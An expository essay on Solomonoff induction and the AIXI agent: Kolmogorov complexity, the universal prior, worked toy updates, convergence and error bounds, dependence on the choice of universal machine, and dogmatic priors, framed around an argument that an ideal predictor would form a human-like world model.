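# Solomonoff induction, AIXI and human-like world models

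## What are Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and what is claimed about their world models?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. It covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives those with shorter programs more initial credence, and revises these credences by Bayes' rule as data come in. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses the same method to predict the results of its actions, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. Ray Solomonoff proposed Solomonoff induction in 1964, and Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000. No computer can carry out either one exactly, so researchers treat them as ideals for studying what reasoning would look like with unlimited computing power.

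Solomonoff induction and AIXI both start with almost no information about the world, yet theorems show that Solomonoff induction's predictions become very good under fairly weak conditions. The two ideals might therefore seem to show what any good enough reasoner would come to believe. Would a reasoner with unlimited computation, given only a stream of sensory data, form a picture of the world like the human one, with trees, tables and other people in it? One argument that it would has six steps, which follow the definitions.

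### Sensory data as a string of bits

The basic task is to predict the next symbol of a sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines a predictor as a function that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and returns a probability for each possible next bit. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this task covers much of what learning about the world involves, because classification, regression and concept learning can all take the form of continuing a sequence. They add that decision-makers care about future data, since the data already seen cannot change.

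*Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the mathematical explanation website Arbital, illustrates prediction with a robot that has a webcam. The camera records 1920 by 1080 pixels at 32 bits of colour per pixel and 60 frames a second, which comes to about 66 million bits per frame and 4 billion bits per second. Dust specks and quantum noise make it impossible to predict the next frame exactly, so the predictor spreads probability over all possible frames. It should give most of that probability to frames that plausibly continue the scene.

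Questions about the world then become questions about future data. To ask how likely it is that Canada will invade the United States, Yudkowsky's characters treat everything a person has ever seen and heard as one long string of bits, and ask for the probability that its next 300 million seconds will contain an image of a news page with a headline reporting the invasion. No part of the string is labelled "Canada" or "news page".

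### Program length and Kolmogorov complexity

A predictor that treats all strings of a given length as equally likely can learn nothing, because each next bit has probability one half whatever came before. To learn from the past, a predictor has to favour some continuations over others, and Solomonoff proposed favouring those that short programs produce.

A universal Turing machine is a computer that can run any program. Fix one such machine and call it *U*. Programs for *U* are themselves strings of bits, and the length of a program *p*, written |*p*|, is the number of bits in it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x* is the length of the shortest program that makes *U* print *x* and stop:

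$$K(x) = \min_p\{\,|p| : U(p)=x\,\}$$

A string of one million ones has low complexity because a short program with a loop prints it. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity near one million, because the shortest way to specify them is to list them. For any string *x*, *K*(*x*) exceeds the length of *x* by at most a term that grows with the logarithm of that length (Hutter, 2003, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*). The choice of *U* changes *K*(*x*) by at most a constant.

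This measure of simplicity differs from the everyday one because it counts only the bits in a program, not how long the program runs or how much memory it uses. According to Yudkowsky's dialogue, nineteenth-century critics invoked Occam's razor against the idea that hazy patches in the sky were distant galaxies, because that would multiply the number of stars. The objection fails on this measure, since a rule that produces a hundred billion stars can be as short as a rule that produces one. A part can also be more complex than the whole that contains it. A few lines of code can generate a library of all possible books, but a program that prints one particular book has to specify which one, and that takes about as many bits as the book's shortest description. Similarly, the laws of a physical universe might fit in a few kilobytes, but a record of what one observer sees, such as a day of video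 from one spot on Earth, would not.

### The universal prior

Now feed *U* random bits, one fair coin toss after another, and let it print whatever it prints. The universal prior of a string *x*, written *M*(*x*), is the probability that the output begins with *x*. A particular program of *n* bits turns up with probability 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-|p|}$$

where *x*\* stands for any output that starts with *x*. The sum runs over minimal programs, which means that *U* has printed all of *x* on reading the last bit of *p* and not before. Without that restriction the sum would count the same program again and again with idle bits tacked on the end. The restriction also means that no program in the sum is the beginning of another one, and this keeps the total at or below 1. (If 0, 1 and 01 all counted as programs, the weights would already come to 1¼.)

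The shortest program for *x* contributes the largest term, so *M*(*x*) is at least 2<sup>−*K*(*x*)</sup>. The sum also includes longer programs. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a compromise between Epicurus's principle of discarding no theory consistent with the observations and the advice, attributed to William of Occam, to keep only the simplest.

Prediction is division. After data *x*, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

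$$M(1\mid x)=\frac{M(x1)}{M(x)}$$

Some programs print *x* and then run forever without printing another bit, so *M*(*x*0) and *M*(*x*1) can add up to less than *M*(*x*). Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure, and one can rescale the two values to sum to 1.

*M* has a second form, which looks more like ordinary Bayesian statistics. Let a hypothesis ν be a rule that assigns a probability ν(*x*) to every string, such as "each bit is a fair coin toss". Then

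$$M(x)=\sum_{\nu}w_\nu\,\nu(x)$$

where ν ranges over all the rules that a program can approximate from below and *w*<sub>ν</sub> is the prior weight of each. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains why the two forms agree. One can build *U* so that it reads its input in two parts. The first part describes a smaller machine, and the rest is random input for that machine. The smaller machine turns its random input into a random output, which amounts to a probabilistic hypothesis, and the weight *w*<sub>ν</sub> is the chance that the random tape opens with a description of a machine that behaves like ν. Sampling one program is therefore the same as first drawing some probabilistic laws, with short ones more likely, and then letting those laws generate a history. Many expositions put 2<sup>−*K*(ν)</sup> in place of *w*<sub>ν</sub>. The resulting mixture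 agrees with *M* up to a constant factor, though the weights of single hypotheses can differ.

### A toy update

Suppose there were only four programs. Their codes and outputs are invented:

| Program | Code | Output | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 forever | 00 | 000000… | 1/4 |
| B: repeat 01 | 010 | 010101… | 1/8 |
| C: repeat 0110 | 0110 | 011001… | 1/16 |
| D: repeat 010 | 01110 | 010010… | 1/32 |

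No code begins with another, as the restriction requires. The weights sum to 15/32, and dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

The first bit is 0. All four programs print 0 first, so their weights don't change. Program A predicts that the second bit will be 0 and the other three predict 1, so 1 has probability 7/15. The second bit is 1, which eliminates A, the program with the most weight. The remaining weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, or 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 after renormalising. B and D both predict that the third bit will be 0, so 0 has probability 5/7. The third bit is 0, which eliminates C and leaves B with probability 4/5 and D with 1/5. B predicts that the fourth bit will be 1, so 1 has probability 4/5. The fourth bit is 0, which eliminates B. Only D remains, the program with the smallest prior weight, and it predicts that the next bit will be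 1.

With the full universal prior, that last prediction would not be certain, because infinitely many other programs also print 0100 and then continue differently. As an example, we can add just one of them, a fair coin, and give it the unused five-bit code 01111. The coin hypothesis never contradicts the data, but it assigns probability 1/2 to each bit, and so 1/16 to the four bits seen. Its weight therefore falls from 1/32 to 1/512, while D's stays at 1/32. The odds are now 16 to 1 for D, and the probability that the next bit is 1 is 16/17 + (1/17 × 1/2), or 33/34.

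Counting programs gives the same figure. Suppose that after reading 01111, the machine copies the rest of its input to its output. The program that prints 0100 this way is 01111 followed by 0100, which is nine bits long and has weight 2<sup>−9</sup> = 1/512. A deterministic machine can thus handle chance by having the random bits in its program, which makes the program longer.

With probabilistic hypotheses, updating multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the observed bit, then rescales the results. Striking out a hypothesis is the special case in which that probability is zero. A more complex hypothesis starts with a lower weight but can catch up by fitting the data better. In an example from the Arbital dialogue, a barrel yields a green ball and then a white one. This sequence has a probability of 1/6 if the mix of colours is unknown, about 1/4 if the barrel held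 ten balls of each colour, and 1/2 if the colours strictly alternate. If the three hypotheses began with simplicity-based weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, they are now about equally likely.

### From prediction to action

Solomonoff induction only watches. For an agent the data depend on what it does, and Hutter's AIXI extends the universal prior to cover this. Time runs in cycles. In cycle *k* the agent outputs an action *a*<sub>k</sub>, and the environment returns a percept *e*<sub>k</sub>, which consists of an observation *o*<sub>k</sub> (a camera image, for instance) and a number *r*<sub>k</sub>, the reward. An environment is now a program *q* that reads actions and prints percepts, and its prior weight is 2<sup>−|*q*|</sup> as before. In a notation close to that of Hutter, AIXI chooses

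$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\,\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-|q|}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum collects the weight of every environment program that would answer the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub> with exactly the percepts *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>m</sub>. The early part of both lists is the agent's actual past, so a program that conflicts with the record drops out here, just as A, B and C did above. What remains measures how plausible each possible future is. (Strictly one should divide by the weight of the past to get a probability, but the divisor is the same for every action and does not affect the choice.)

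The bracket to its left adds up the rewards from now until cycle *m*. This sum is a separate factor from the plausibility of the future that contains those rewards. The horizon, *m*, is the last cycle that counts, and the theory does not specify its value. An agent without a final cycle instead needs a way to discount distant rewards, and there is no uniquely correct one.

The formula then alternates sums and maxima. Each sum over *e* averages over what the environment might do, and each maximum over *a* picks the best action given what has happened so far. Chess programs search in a similar way, but they assume the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average. The order matters because a later action can depend on percepts that arrive before it. AIXI therefore compares contingent plans, which is better than optimising a fixed list of moves. The order also means that AIXI explores without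 a special rule for exploring. An action that reveals which environment program is right improves all later choices, and the value the formula assigns to that action includes this benefit.

A small example, adapted from one that Hutter calls HeavenHell, shows how AIXI chooses an action. Two environment programs fit the history so far, and in both, the next action fixes the reward at either 1 or 0 for every remaining cycle. Action 1 leads to the reward of 1 in the first program, which has 3 bits, while action 0 does so in the second, which has 5 bits. Over 100 cycles, action 1 scores 100/8 and action 0 scores 100/32, so AIXI takes action 1. If the 5-bit program is the true one, AIXI gets no reward in any remaining cycle. Hutter used the pair to show that no single agent can do well in both environments. AIXI does best on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior,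 which is a weaker property than doing best in each.

### Who introduced what, and why neither ideal can run

Solomonoff's 1964 paper offered several constructions for prediction, including a mixture over all computable probability measures, which he noted no algorithm can compute. Andrey Kolmogorov proposed the length of the shortest program as a measure of information in 1965, and Gregory Chaitin arrived at related ideas from 1966 on. Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous. According to Sterkenburg, Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, supplied the precise framework of semimeasures in 1970 and 1971. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. Hutter combined this theory with sequential decision theory in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*,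 where he called the agent AIξ after the Greek letter he used for the universal prior. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005.

Solomonoff induction is incomputable, as any predictor that learns every computable sequence must be. Sterkenburg traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at each point and writing down a bit to which the forecast gives a probability of one half or less. The sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never learns it. A computer can still approximate *M*(*x*) from below by running all programs side by side and adding 2<sup>−|*p*|</sup> whenever another program *p* prints *x*. The total gets ever closer to the true value, but the computer cannot determine how close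 it is. For AIXI, Hutter described a cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to length *l* with at most *t* steps per cycle. It needs on the order of *t* · 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps, which is finite but far too many to be practical.

AIXI still features in discussions of advanced AI, mainly as an upper limit. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who are mostly at Google DeepMind and include Hutter, place machine intelligence on a continuum with AIXI at the upper end. They measure intelligence by the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average reward over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Because AIXI is a learning algorithm, they argue that it is fair to compare it with a neural network's architecture and training procedure, or to compare a trained network with an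 AIXI that has seen the same training data. They also suggest that training a large model to predict text from the internet is a resource-bounded approximation to universal compression, but they call the arguments for pushing this approach all the way to superintelligence incomplete and inconclusive. They list several shortcomings of the theory, including that AIXI is incomputable and so does not appear among its own hypotheses, and that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice.

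### The simplicity-prior argument

A world model here means whatever in a predictor represents its expectations about the source of its data. Genewein and colleagues apply the term to AIXI's whole mixture of environments, weighted by how well each has predicted the data so far. So an ideal inductor's world model consists of many programs, although a few may come to hold nearly all the weight.

Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests a sense in which one of these programs describes a world. Laplace's formula gives the chance that the next bit is 1, after *M* ones and *N* zeros, as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), where *M* is just a count. One can read the formula as a forecaster's rule of thumb, or as a description of a billiard table on which a first ball has stopped at a random place and later balls stop to its left or right. The character who defends Solomonoff induction sees no sharp border between rules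 for predicting the world and rules for how the world behaves. When the sceptical character objects that a map is not a territory, the defender retreats to calling the two dual.

The same character suggests that someone who simulated vast numbers of simple universes could look for observers in them whose data match the data received so far, and use the matches to work out where they themselves are in the range of possibilities. The list of all programs includes one that simulates the mathematician Terence Tao in a room. The sceptic adds that a program that already models humans in general needs only slightly more code to model a particular person, such as Abraham Lincoln.

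Remarks like these suggest a longer argument, which we will call the simplicity-prior argument. In this argument, the universal prior leads to a human-like view of the world, which in turn leads to human-like goals.

1. A computable process generates the sensory data. The process may involve chance, so long as a program can compute the probabilities. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* takes the claim that our world is computed as its minimal assumption.
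2. The universal prior gives that process enough weight. Every computable process has a program of some finite length, hence a weight above zero, and if the laws of nature are simple the weight is not too small for experience to raise it.
3. Updating on the data makes the predictions accurate. Hypotheses that forecast badly lose weight with every bit, and the forecasts of the mixture approach those of the true process.
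4. The model behind these predictions describes the external world that people describe. The data come from cameras, eyes and ears in a world of physical things, and the shortest good explanation of them is that world.
5. The model contains human concepts, including a model of human minds. Trees, prices and promises are patterns that help to predict what happens next, and much of what people do and say is predictable only to something that represents what they believe and want.
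6. An agent with such a model therefore shares human goals, or will serve them. It understands what people value and why they value it, and it acts on that understanding.

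## What do the theorems guarantee about prediction?

The first three steps of the simplicity-prior argument are about prediction, and most of what mathematicians have proved about them comes from one easy observation. The universal prior *M*(*x*) is a sum of terms *w*<sub>ν</sub>ν(*x*), one for each hypothesis ν, and none of the terms is negative. The sum is therefore at least as large as any single term:

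$$M(x)\ \ge\ w_\nu\,\nu(x)\qquad\text{for every string }x\text{ and every hypothesis }\nu$$

Mathematicians call this property dominance. If any hypothesis gives the data a high probability, the mixture cannot give them a very low one.

### A fixed budget of errors

Getting from dominance to accuracy takes a way of scoring forecasts. The usual score is logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability *p* to the bit that actually came loses −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is nothing if it was certain, 1 if it said one half and 2 if it said one quarter. Adding these losses corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the total loss on a string *x* is −log<sub>2</sub> *M*(*x*) for the mixture and −log<sub>2</sub> ν(*x*) for a hypothesis ν. The mixture's extra loss is the difference:

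$$\log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{M(x)}\ \le\ \log_2\frac{\nu(x)}{w_\nu\,\nu(x)}\ =\ -\log_2 w_\nu$$

The bound does not grow with more data, and it holds for every string, including one that an adversary picked to make the mixture predict badly.

The toy update in the previous section is an example. The four-program mixture gave the four bits 0100 probabilities of 1, 7/15, 5/7 and 1/5. These multiply to 1/15, program D's initial share of the weight, so the total loss was log<sub>2</sub> 15, about 3.9 bits. With only D left, the mixture assigns probability 1 to each bit D predicts, so it loses nothing more as long as D is right.

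Suppose that a 1,000-bit program generates the data without randomness. This program has a loss of zero and a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, so the universal predictor loses at most 1,000 bits in total, however long it runs. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times. The predictor loses fewer bits on smaller errors, so the bound allows more of them. It can give the actual bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 6,578 times, and 0.99 or less about 69,000 times. Rathmanner and Hutter add that long-range forecasts also improve, and the predictor eventually gives a probability near 1 to the true continuation over any number of bits.

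A thousand errors is very few for a webcam that delivers 4 billion bits a second, but the theorem limits only the number of errors, not when they occur. For example, a program that prints a trillion zeros and then switches to ones is only slightly longer than one that prints zeros forever. A predictor watching the first program's output will be confident and correct for a trillion bits, and will then confidently predict a zero when the stream switches to ones. If the shortest program for the data has more bits than the predictor will ever see, the bound allows an error on every bit.

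### Data with chance in them

Most real data are noisy, and no predictor can foresee each toss of a coin. The best it can do is give the same probabilities as the process that generates the data. Let μ be that process, and assume that a program can compute its probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter state the guarantee in terms of the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two forecasts agree and grows as they separate:

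$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a}\big(\sqrt{M(a\mid x_{<t})}-\sqrt{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

The inner sum runs over the possible next symbols *a*, and *x*<sub><*t*</sub> is the data before time *t*. With weights of 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>, the right-hand side is *K*(μ) ln 2. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* attributes the original version to Solomonoff, who used the ordinary squared difference between the probabilities and also obtained a bound set by the complexity of the true process.

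On data from μ, no forecaster has a lower average loss than μ itself, so the mixture's expected extra loss at each step is zero or more. Dominance puts a finite limit on the total of these extra losses, so they must shrink towards zero. Each one, in natural-logarithm units, is at least as large as the squared distance between the mixture's forecast and μ's. The mixture's probabilities therefore converge to the true ones with probability one.

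For example, if μ has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the bound is about 693. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.7 and the mixture predicts 0.5, the squared distance is about 0.042. On average, the mixture can make an error of this size at most about 16,400 times.

Convergence "with probability one" can still fail on some sequences. A fair coin could land heads forever. Because a very short program prints nothing but heads, the probability the mixture assigns to heads would then approach one, while the true probability stayed at one half. The mixture would not converge to μ, but the theorem still holds because a fair coin has zero probability of producing this sequence.

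Good forecasts also lead to good decisions. If each forecast is used to choose an action with a loss between 0 and 1, Rathmanner and Hutter report that the square root of the mixture's total expected loss exceeds the square root of the loss of someone who knows μ by at most √(2 ln(1/*w*<sub>μ</sub>)). For a 1,000-bit process, this bound is about 37. If the informed person's total expected loss is one million, the mixture's is at most about 1.076 million, and the relative gap shrinks as the totals grow. The result covers decisions that don't influence the data, and agents whose actions change what they see are harder to analyze.

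### If nature is not computable

All of this assumes step 1. Rathmanner and Hutter defend the assumption by arguing that every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg replies that this claim is hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that, as far as he knows, nature does not share the computational limits of statisticians. No theorem about the universal prior can settle whether the assumption holds, because the data seen up to any point form a finite string, and every finite string has a program that prints it.

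The bound on extra loss holds even if step 1 is false, because its proof doesn't rely on a true process. For example, if every second bit of a stream is 0 and the bits between come from an uncomputable source, a short program can predict the zeros and assign probability one half to each possible value of the other bits. The universal predictor loses at most a few bits more than this program does. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) distinguishes universally reliable methods, which do nearly as well as one could by knowing the actual mechanism, from universally optimal methods, which do nearly as well as any other method. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had hoped to justify induction in the second way, by showing that it succeeds whenever success is possible.

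Optimality is a weak substitute in the simplicity-prior argument. Step 4 of that argument is that the model describes the world the data come from, but a predictor might predict about as well as its rivals without any true hypothesis in its mixture.

### The choice of machine

Step 2 is the claim that the true process gets enough weight. Its weight is above zero, but the size depends on the choice of universal machine, because a process with a short program on one machine may need a long program on another.

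Suppose that a 500-bit program makes one universal machine, *V*, behave like another, *U*. Putting this emulator in front of a program for *U* gives a program for *V* that is 500 bits longer. A hypothesis with weight *w* on *U* therefore has a weight of at least 2<sup>−500</sup>*w* on *V*. If *U* can also emulate *V* with 500 bits, the same holds in reverse. Changing the machine can multiply or divide a weight by as much as 2<sup>*c*</sup>, where *c* is the length of the emulator. For *c* = 500, that factor is about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup>.

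A predictor based on the wrong machine incurs at most 500 extra bits of loss, which is the amount of data the webcam delivers in an eighth of a microsecond. But data change the odds between two hypotheses only when the hypotheses give the data different probabilities. Suppose one program prints zeros forever and another switches to ones after a trillion bits. If the steady program is 20 bits long on *U* and the switching program is 60, the odds are 2<sup>40</sup> to 1 for the steady one. On *V*, which has the switch as a built-in instruction, the switching program might be 20 bits long and the steady one 520, making the odds 2<sup>500</sup> to 1 for the switching one. Those odds won't change during the first trillion bits, because both programs predict every one of those bits perfectly.

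A universal machine can have almost any bias. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, however complex, some universal machine has a one-bit program for it. They regard such machines as pathological, like a computer with a long arbitrary number wired into its hardware, and propose to call a machine natural if an agreed reference machine can emulate it with a short program. They admit this is circular, because someone has to choose the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this circularity by weighting machines according to how easily they emulate one another and looking for a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists.

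A common reply is that the differences between universal predictors disappear as data accumulate. If a computable process generates the data, any two universal predictors converge to the true probabilities with probability one, and so converge to each other. Sterkenburg points out that this does not extend to every sequence, since for any two universal predictors there are some sequences on which their forecasts never converge. Every computable process has zero probability of producing such a sequence, so a defender who accepts step 1 can ignore these sequences, but someone who doubts step 1 can't rule them out this way. Even given step 1, convergence is a result about the limit, so it doesn't determine which of two well-confirmed programs a predictor with a finite record should trust for its next forecast.

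Sterkenburg's other criticism is that convergence doesn't depend on favoring simple hypotheses. The proof uses dominance, which requires only that every hypothesis have some positive weight. One could put the hypotheses in an arbitrary order and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the predictions would still converge to the truth. Simplicity affects only the size of the bound. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that any other reasonable prior gives approximately the same bounds as the universal one, or weaker bounds. But the approximation holds only up to a constant that depends on the machine, and a constant of 500 bits can reverse the order of two hypotheses, as it did above. The success of universal prediction is therefore no evidence that the world is simple, or that the hypotheses that have the most weight would seem simple to a person.

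### Why no computer program is universal

Putnam argued that a computable predictor must fail on some computable sequence. Laplace's rule, which gives a 1 the probability (ones so far + 1)/(bits so far + 2), is an example. It fails on the sequence whose next bit is always whichever bit the rule gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie.

Laplace's rule starts by assigning probability 1/2 to a 1, and the opponent writes 0. The probability of a 1 falls to 1/3, so the opponent writes 1. The probability then returns to 1/2 and the opponent writes 0, after which it falls to 2/5 and the opponent writes 1. A very short program can print the resulting sequence, 010101…, but Laplace's rule never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

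The same strategy works against any computable predictor. It fails against the universal predictor only because the opponent cannot compute that predictor's forecasts. Correspondingly, *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* shows that no semimeasure whose values a program can estimate to any chosen accuracy dominates all computable probability measures.

A program can still approximate *M*(*x*) from below, but a forecast is a quotient of two such values, and the approximations of both keep rising as the program runs. Sterkenburg stresses that the approximate forecast can therefore get worse before it gets better. Anyone who uses it to predict has to stop the program at some point. If a computable rule decides when, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which an opponent can defeat.

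This leads to a dilemma that Sterkenburg relays. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that all universal predictors converge, and the objection that nobody can run a universal predictor by saying that computers can approximate one. These answers conflict because two computable approximations need not converge. Let *P* be one such approximation and *D* the sequence that an opponent writes against it. A program can print *D*, so another program can predict with a mixture that gives half its weight to *P* and half to *D*. This mixture may well count as an approximation too, since Sterkenburg shows that any computable predictor does for a suitable machine and suitable limits on computation. If the data are *D*, the two predictors never converge, because the mixture soon gives each correct bit a probability close to one, while *P* never gives it more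 than one half.

An approximator can avoid such cases by ruling out some sequences in advance, but that means assuming more about the world than that it is computable. The convergence theorem still holds for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation, so the dilemma matters little for questions about that ideal. The dilemma does mean that we can't infer that results about the ideal hold for an actual machine, even one designed to approximate it.

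### Starting from what one already knows

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) offer a new defence in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They accept that simplicity depends on the description language, and that one can read any prior as a preference for what is short in some code. They also accept the No Free Lunch results, which show that data alone never favour one prediction over another. In their example, someone has to learn a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, and knows only that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19<sup>16</sup> functions that fit these observations, and exactly 19<sup>15</sup> of them send 0 to any given number, so the observations alone give no reason to predict that 0 goes to 0 rather than to another number. For example, the function *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits all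 three observations and sends 0 to 9.

Past success doesn't remove the need for an initial bias, because learning how to learn is also a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature computes some function and survives a day only if that function correctly answers the day's question. If the original population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth. To do better, the population needs some bias before selection begins. They suggest that chemistry supplied this bias in real evolution, because molecules form simple computing machines more easily than complicated ones.

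They propose replacing simplicity with accessibility. A learner's information vantage point is all the information it already has. They model this as a universal machine *U* that can consult an extra tape *q*, which might contain a snapshot of the World Wide Web. The prior *M*<sup>*q*</sup>(*x*) is the probability that random programs print *x* when they have access to *q*. A short command can fetch a large piece of software from *q*, so a predictor that would take millions of bits to write out may take only a few dozen to call up.

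The main theorem compares *M*<sup>*q*</sup> with a rival predictor μ<sub>*p*</sub>, whose code is *p*. Write *M*<sup>*p*,*q*</sup> for the prior of a learner that has both tapes. Up to a constant that depends only on *U*,

$$\log\frac{\mu_p(x)}{M^q(x)}\ \le\ \log\frac{M^{p}(x)}{M^{q}(x)}\ \le\ \log\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^{q}(x)}$$

The left side is the extra loss of *M*<sup>*q*</sup>. The first inequality again follows from dominance, since a learner with access to *p* can run the rival's code. The second holds because further information never increases the loss by more than a constant. The right side is the algorithmic mutual information between *p* and the data, relative to *q*. It measures how much more probable the data become for someone who already has *q* and is then given *p*. A rival can thus beat *M*<sup>*q*</sup> by a wide margin only if its code contains information about the data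 that the learner lacks, such as next year's sports results. By another theorem in the paper, no short program can create such information, even with random bits.

This improves on the older bound, which used the length of the rival's code. If the rival contains infinitely many random bits unrelated to the data, the older bound is infinite, but the mutual information stays small.

The theorem partly solves the problem of machine dependence. If the learner knows of a better machine, it can find a description of that machine in *q*, so a poor choice of *U* does little harm. But the arbitrariness is now in *q*. Two learners with different vantage points have different priors, and the theorem does not make either prior correct. Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure *M*<sup>*q*</sup> will predict accurately, only that no realistic alternative will do much better. Their predictor is still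 incomputable.

The move also creates a problem for the simplicity-prior argument, which concerns a reasoner that receives only sensory data and has to arrive at the human picture of the world by itself. If *q* holds the World Wide Web, human languages and human categories have short descriptions from the outset, so their presence in the learner's hypotheses is unsurprising. If *q* is empty, the learner is the reasoner the argument describes, but it again depends on the bare machine.

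### Actions that AIXI never takes

Step 3 is weaker for agents than for passive observers. AIXI's forecasts also converge to the truth, but only for the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad the results can be.

Suppose an agent in a corridor with two doors always takes the left one. Two hypotheses differ only in whether the right door leads to a garden or a pit. Both give the agent's actual history the same probability, so the odds between them never change. After a million trips through the left door, the agent's beliefs about the right door are still the ones it started with, even though its predictions may have been perfect.

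Leike and Hutter turn this into a theorem about what they call the dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for each history, even one as simple as "do nothing". They then define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. This environment is a hypothesis in the universal class. A new prior gives it a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. The new prior still gives every hypothesis a positive weight, so it is also universal.

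Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. As long as the agent obeys the policy, hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts, so the agent's credence in hell stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99%. Disobeying is worth at most about 0.0099 on average, which is the remaining credence times the highest possible reward. Obeying is worth the policy's expected reward under the ordinary mixture, and AIXI obeys as long as this stays above 0.01. AIXI does count the value of information, but it calculates that value with its prior, under which exploring has about a 99% chance of leading to hell.

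The machine behind the dogmatic prior doesn't have to be exotic by the usual test of how many bits emulation takes. According to Leike and Hutter, it can emulate the ordinary machine with about −log<sub>2</sub> ε extra bits (7 in this example). Emulating the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one takes more bits because the emulator has to include the policy, but a simple policy adds few. A spectator who switched to the dogmatic machine would lose at most seven extra bits over its whole life, whereas the same switch can decide every action an agent ever takes.

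Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for every bit it predicts correctly, and its dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will then be right a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. It does succeed at this task if its horizon is a single step, because it then ignores any later punishment. The Legg–Hutter intelligence score also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with a different prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior result to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself, by giving each environment a twin with the same hell attached and putting nearly all the weight on the twins.

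One possible remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best available from wherever it finds itself, whichever machine defines its prior. But it has to try actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous, and the guarantee still holds if it falls into a trap and then behaves optimally inside. Ordinary Bayesian agents learn to act well without this extra exploration if they look ever further ahead and no mistake is permanent, which rules out worlds where agents can die.

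An agent can predict its own experience almost perfectly and still be wrong about nearly everything else. Much of a human world model consists of beliefs about things people have never tried, such as what would happen if they drank bleach or insulted a judge. The convergence theorem does not cover these beliefs for AIXI.

### The inside of the model

Every proof in this section treats a hypothesis as a function that takes a string and returns a probability. The dominance inequality depends on ν(*x*) and the weight *w*<sub>ν</sub>, but not on how a program computes ν(*x*). For example, a program that only counts and one that models the billiard table can both implement Laplace's rule. They give the same probability to every string, so the theorems treat them as a single hypothesis. Replacing every program in the mixture with one that computes the same probabilities differently, while keeping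 the weights, would leave all the bounds unchanged.

The same holds for a webcam in a room. A program that tracks a table, a lamp and the light between them may give the same forecasts as a program that transforms arrays of pixels and has no part corresponding to a table. If they do, no data can separate them. Their relative weight depends on their lengths, and hence on the machine. The theorems establish that the forecasts become accurate if a computable process generates the data. Accuracy alone does not determine whether the programs behind those forecasts describe a room, which is the subject of step 4.

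## Would the favoured programs describe an external world with the observer in it?

Step 4 of the simplicity-prior argument is the claim that the model behind good predictions describes the external world. Programs with very different workings can give the same forecasts, so accuracy alone does not establish this. But Solomonoff induction also gives shorter programs more weight, so the claim may still hold if the shortest way to predict a camera's output is to simulate the world in front of it.

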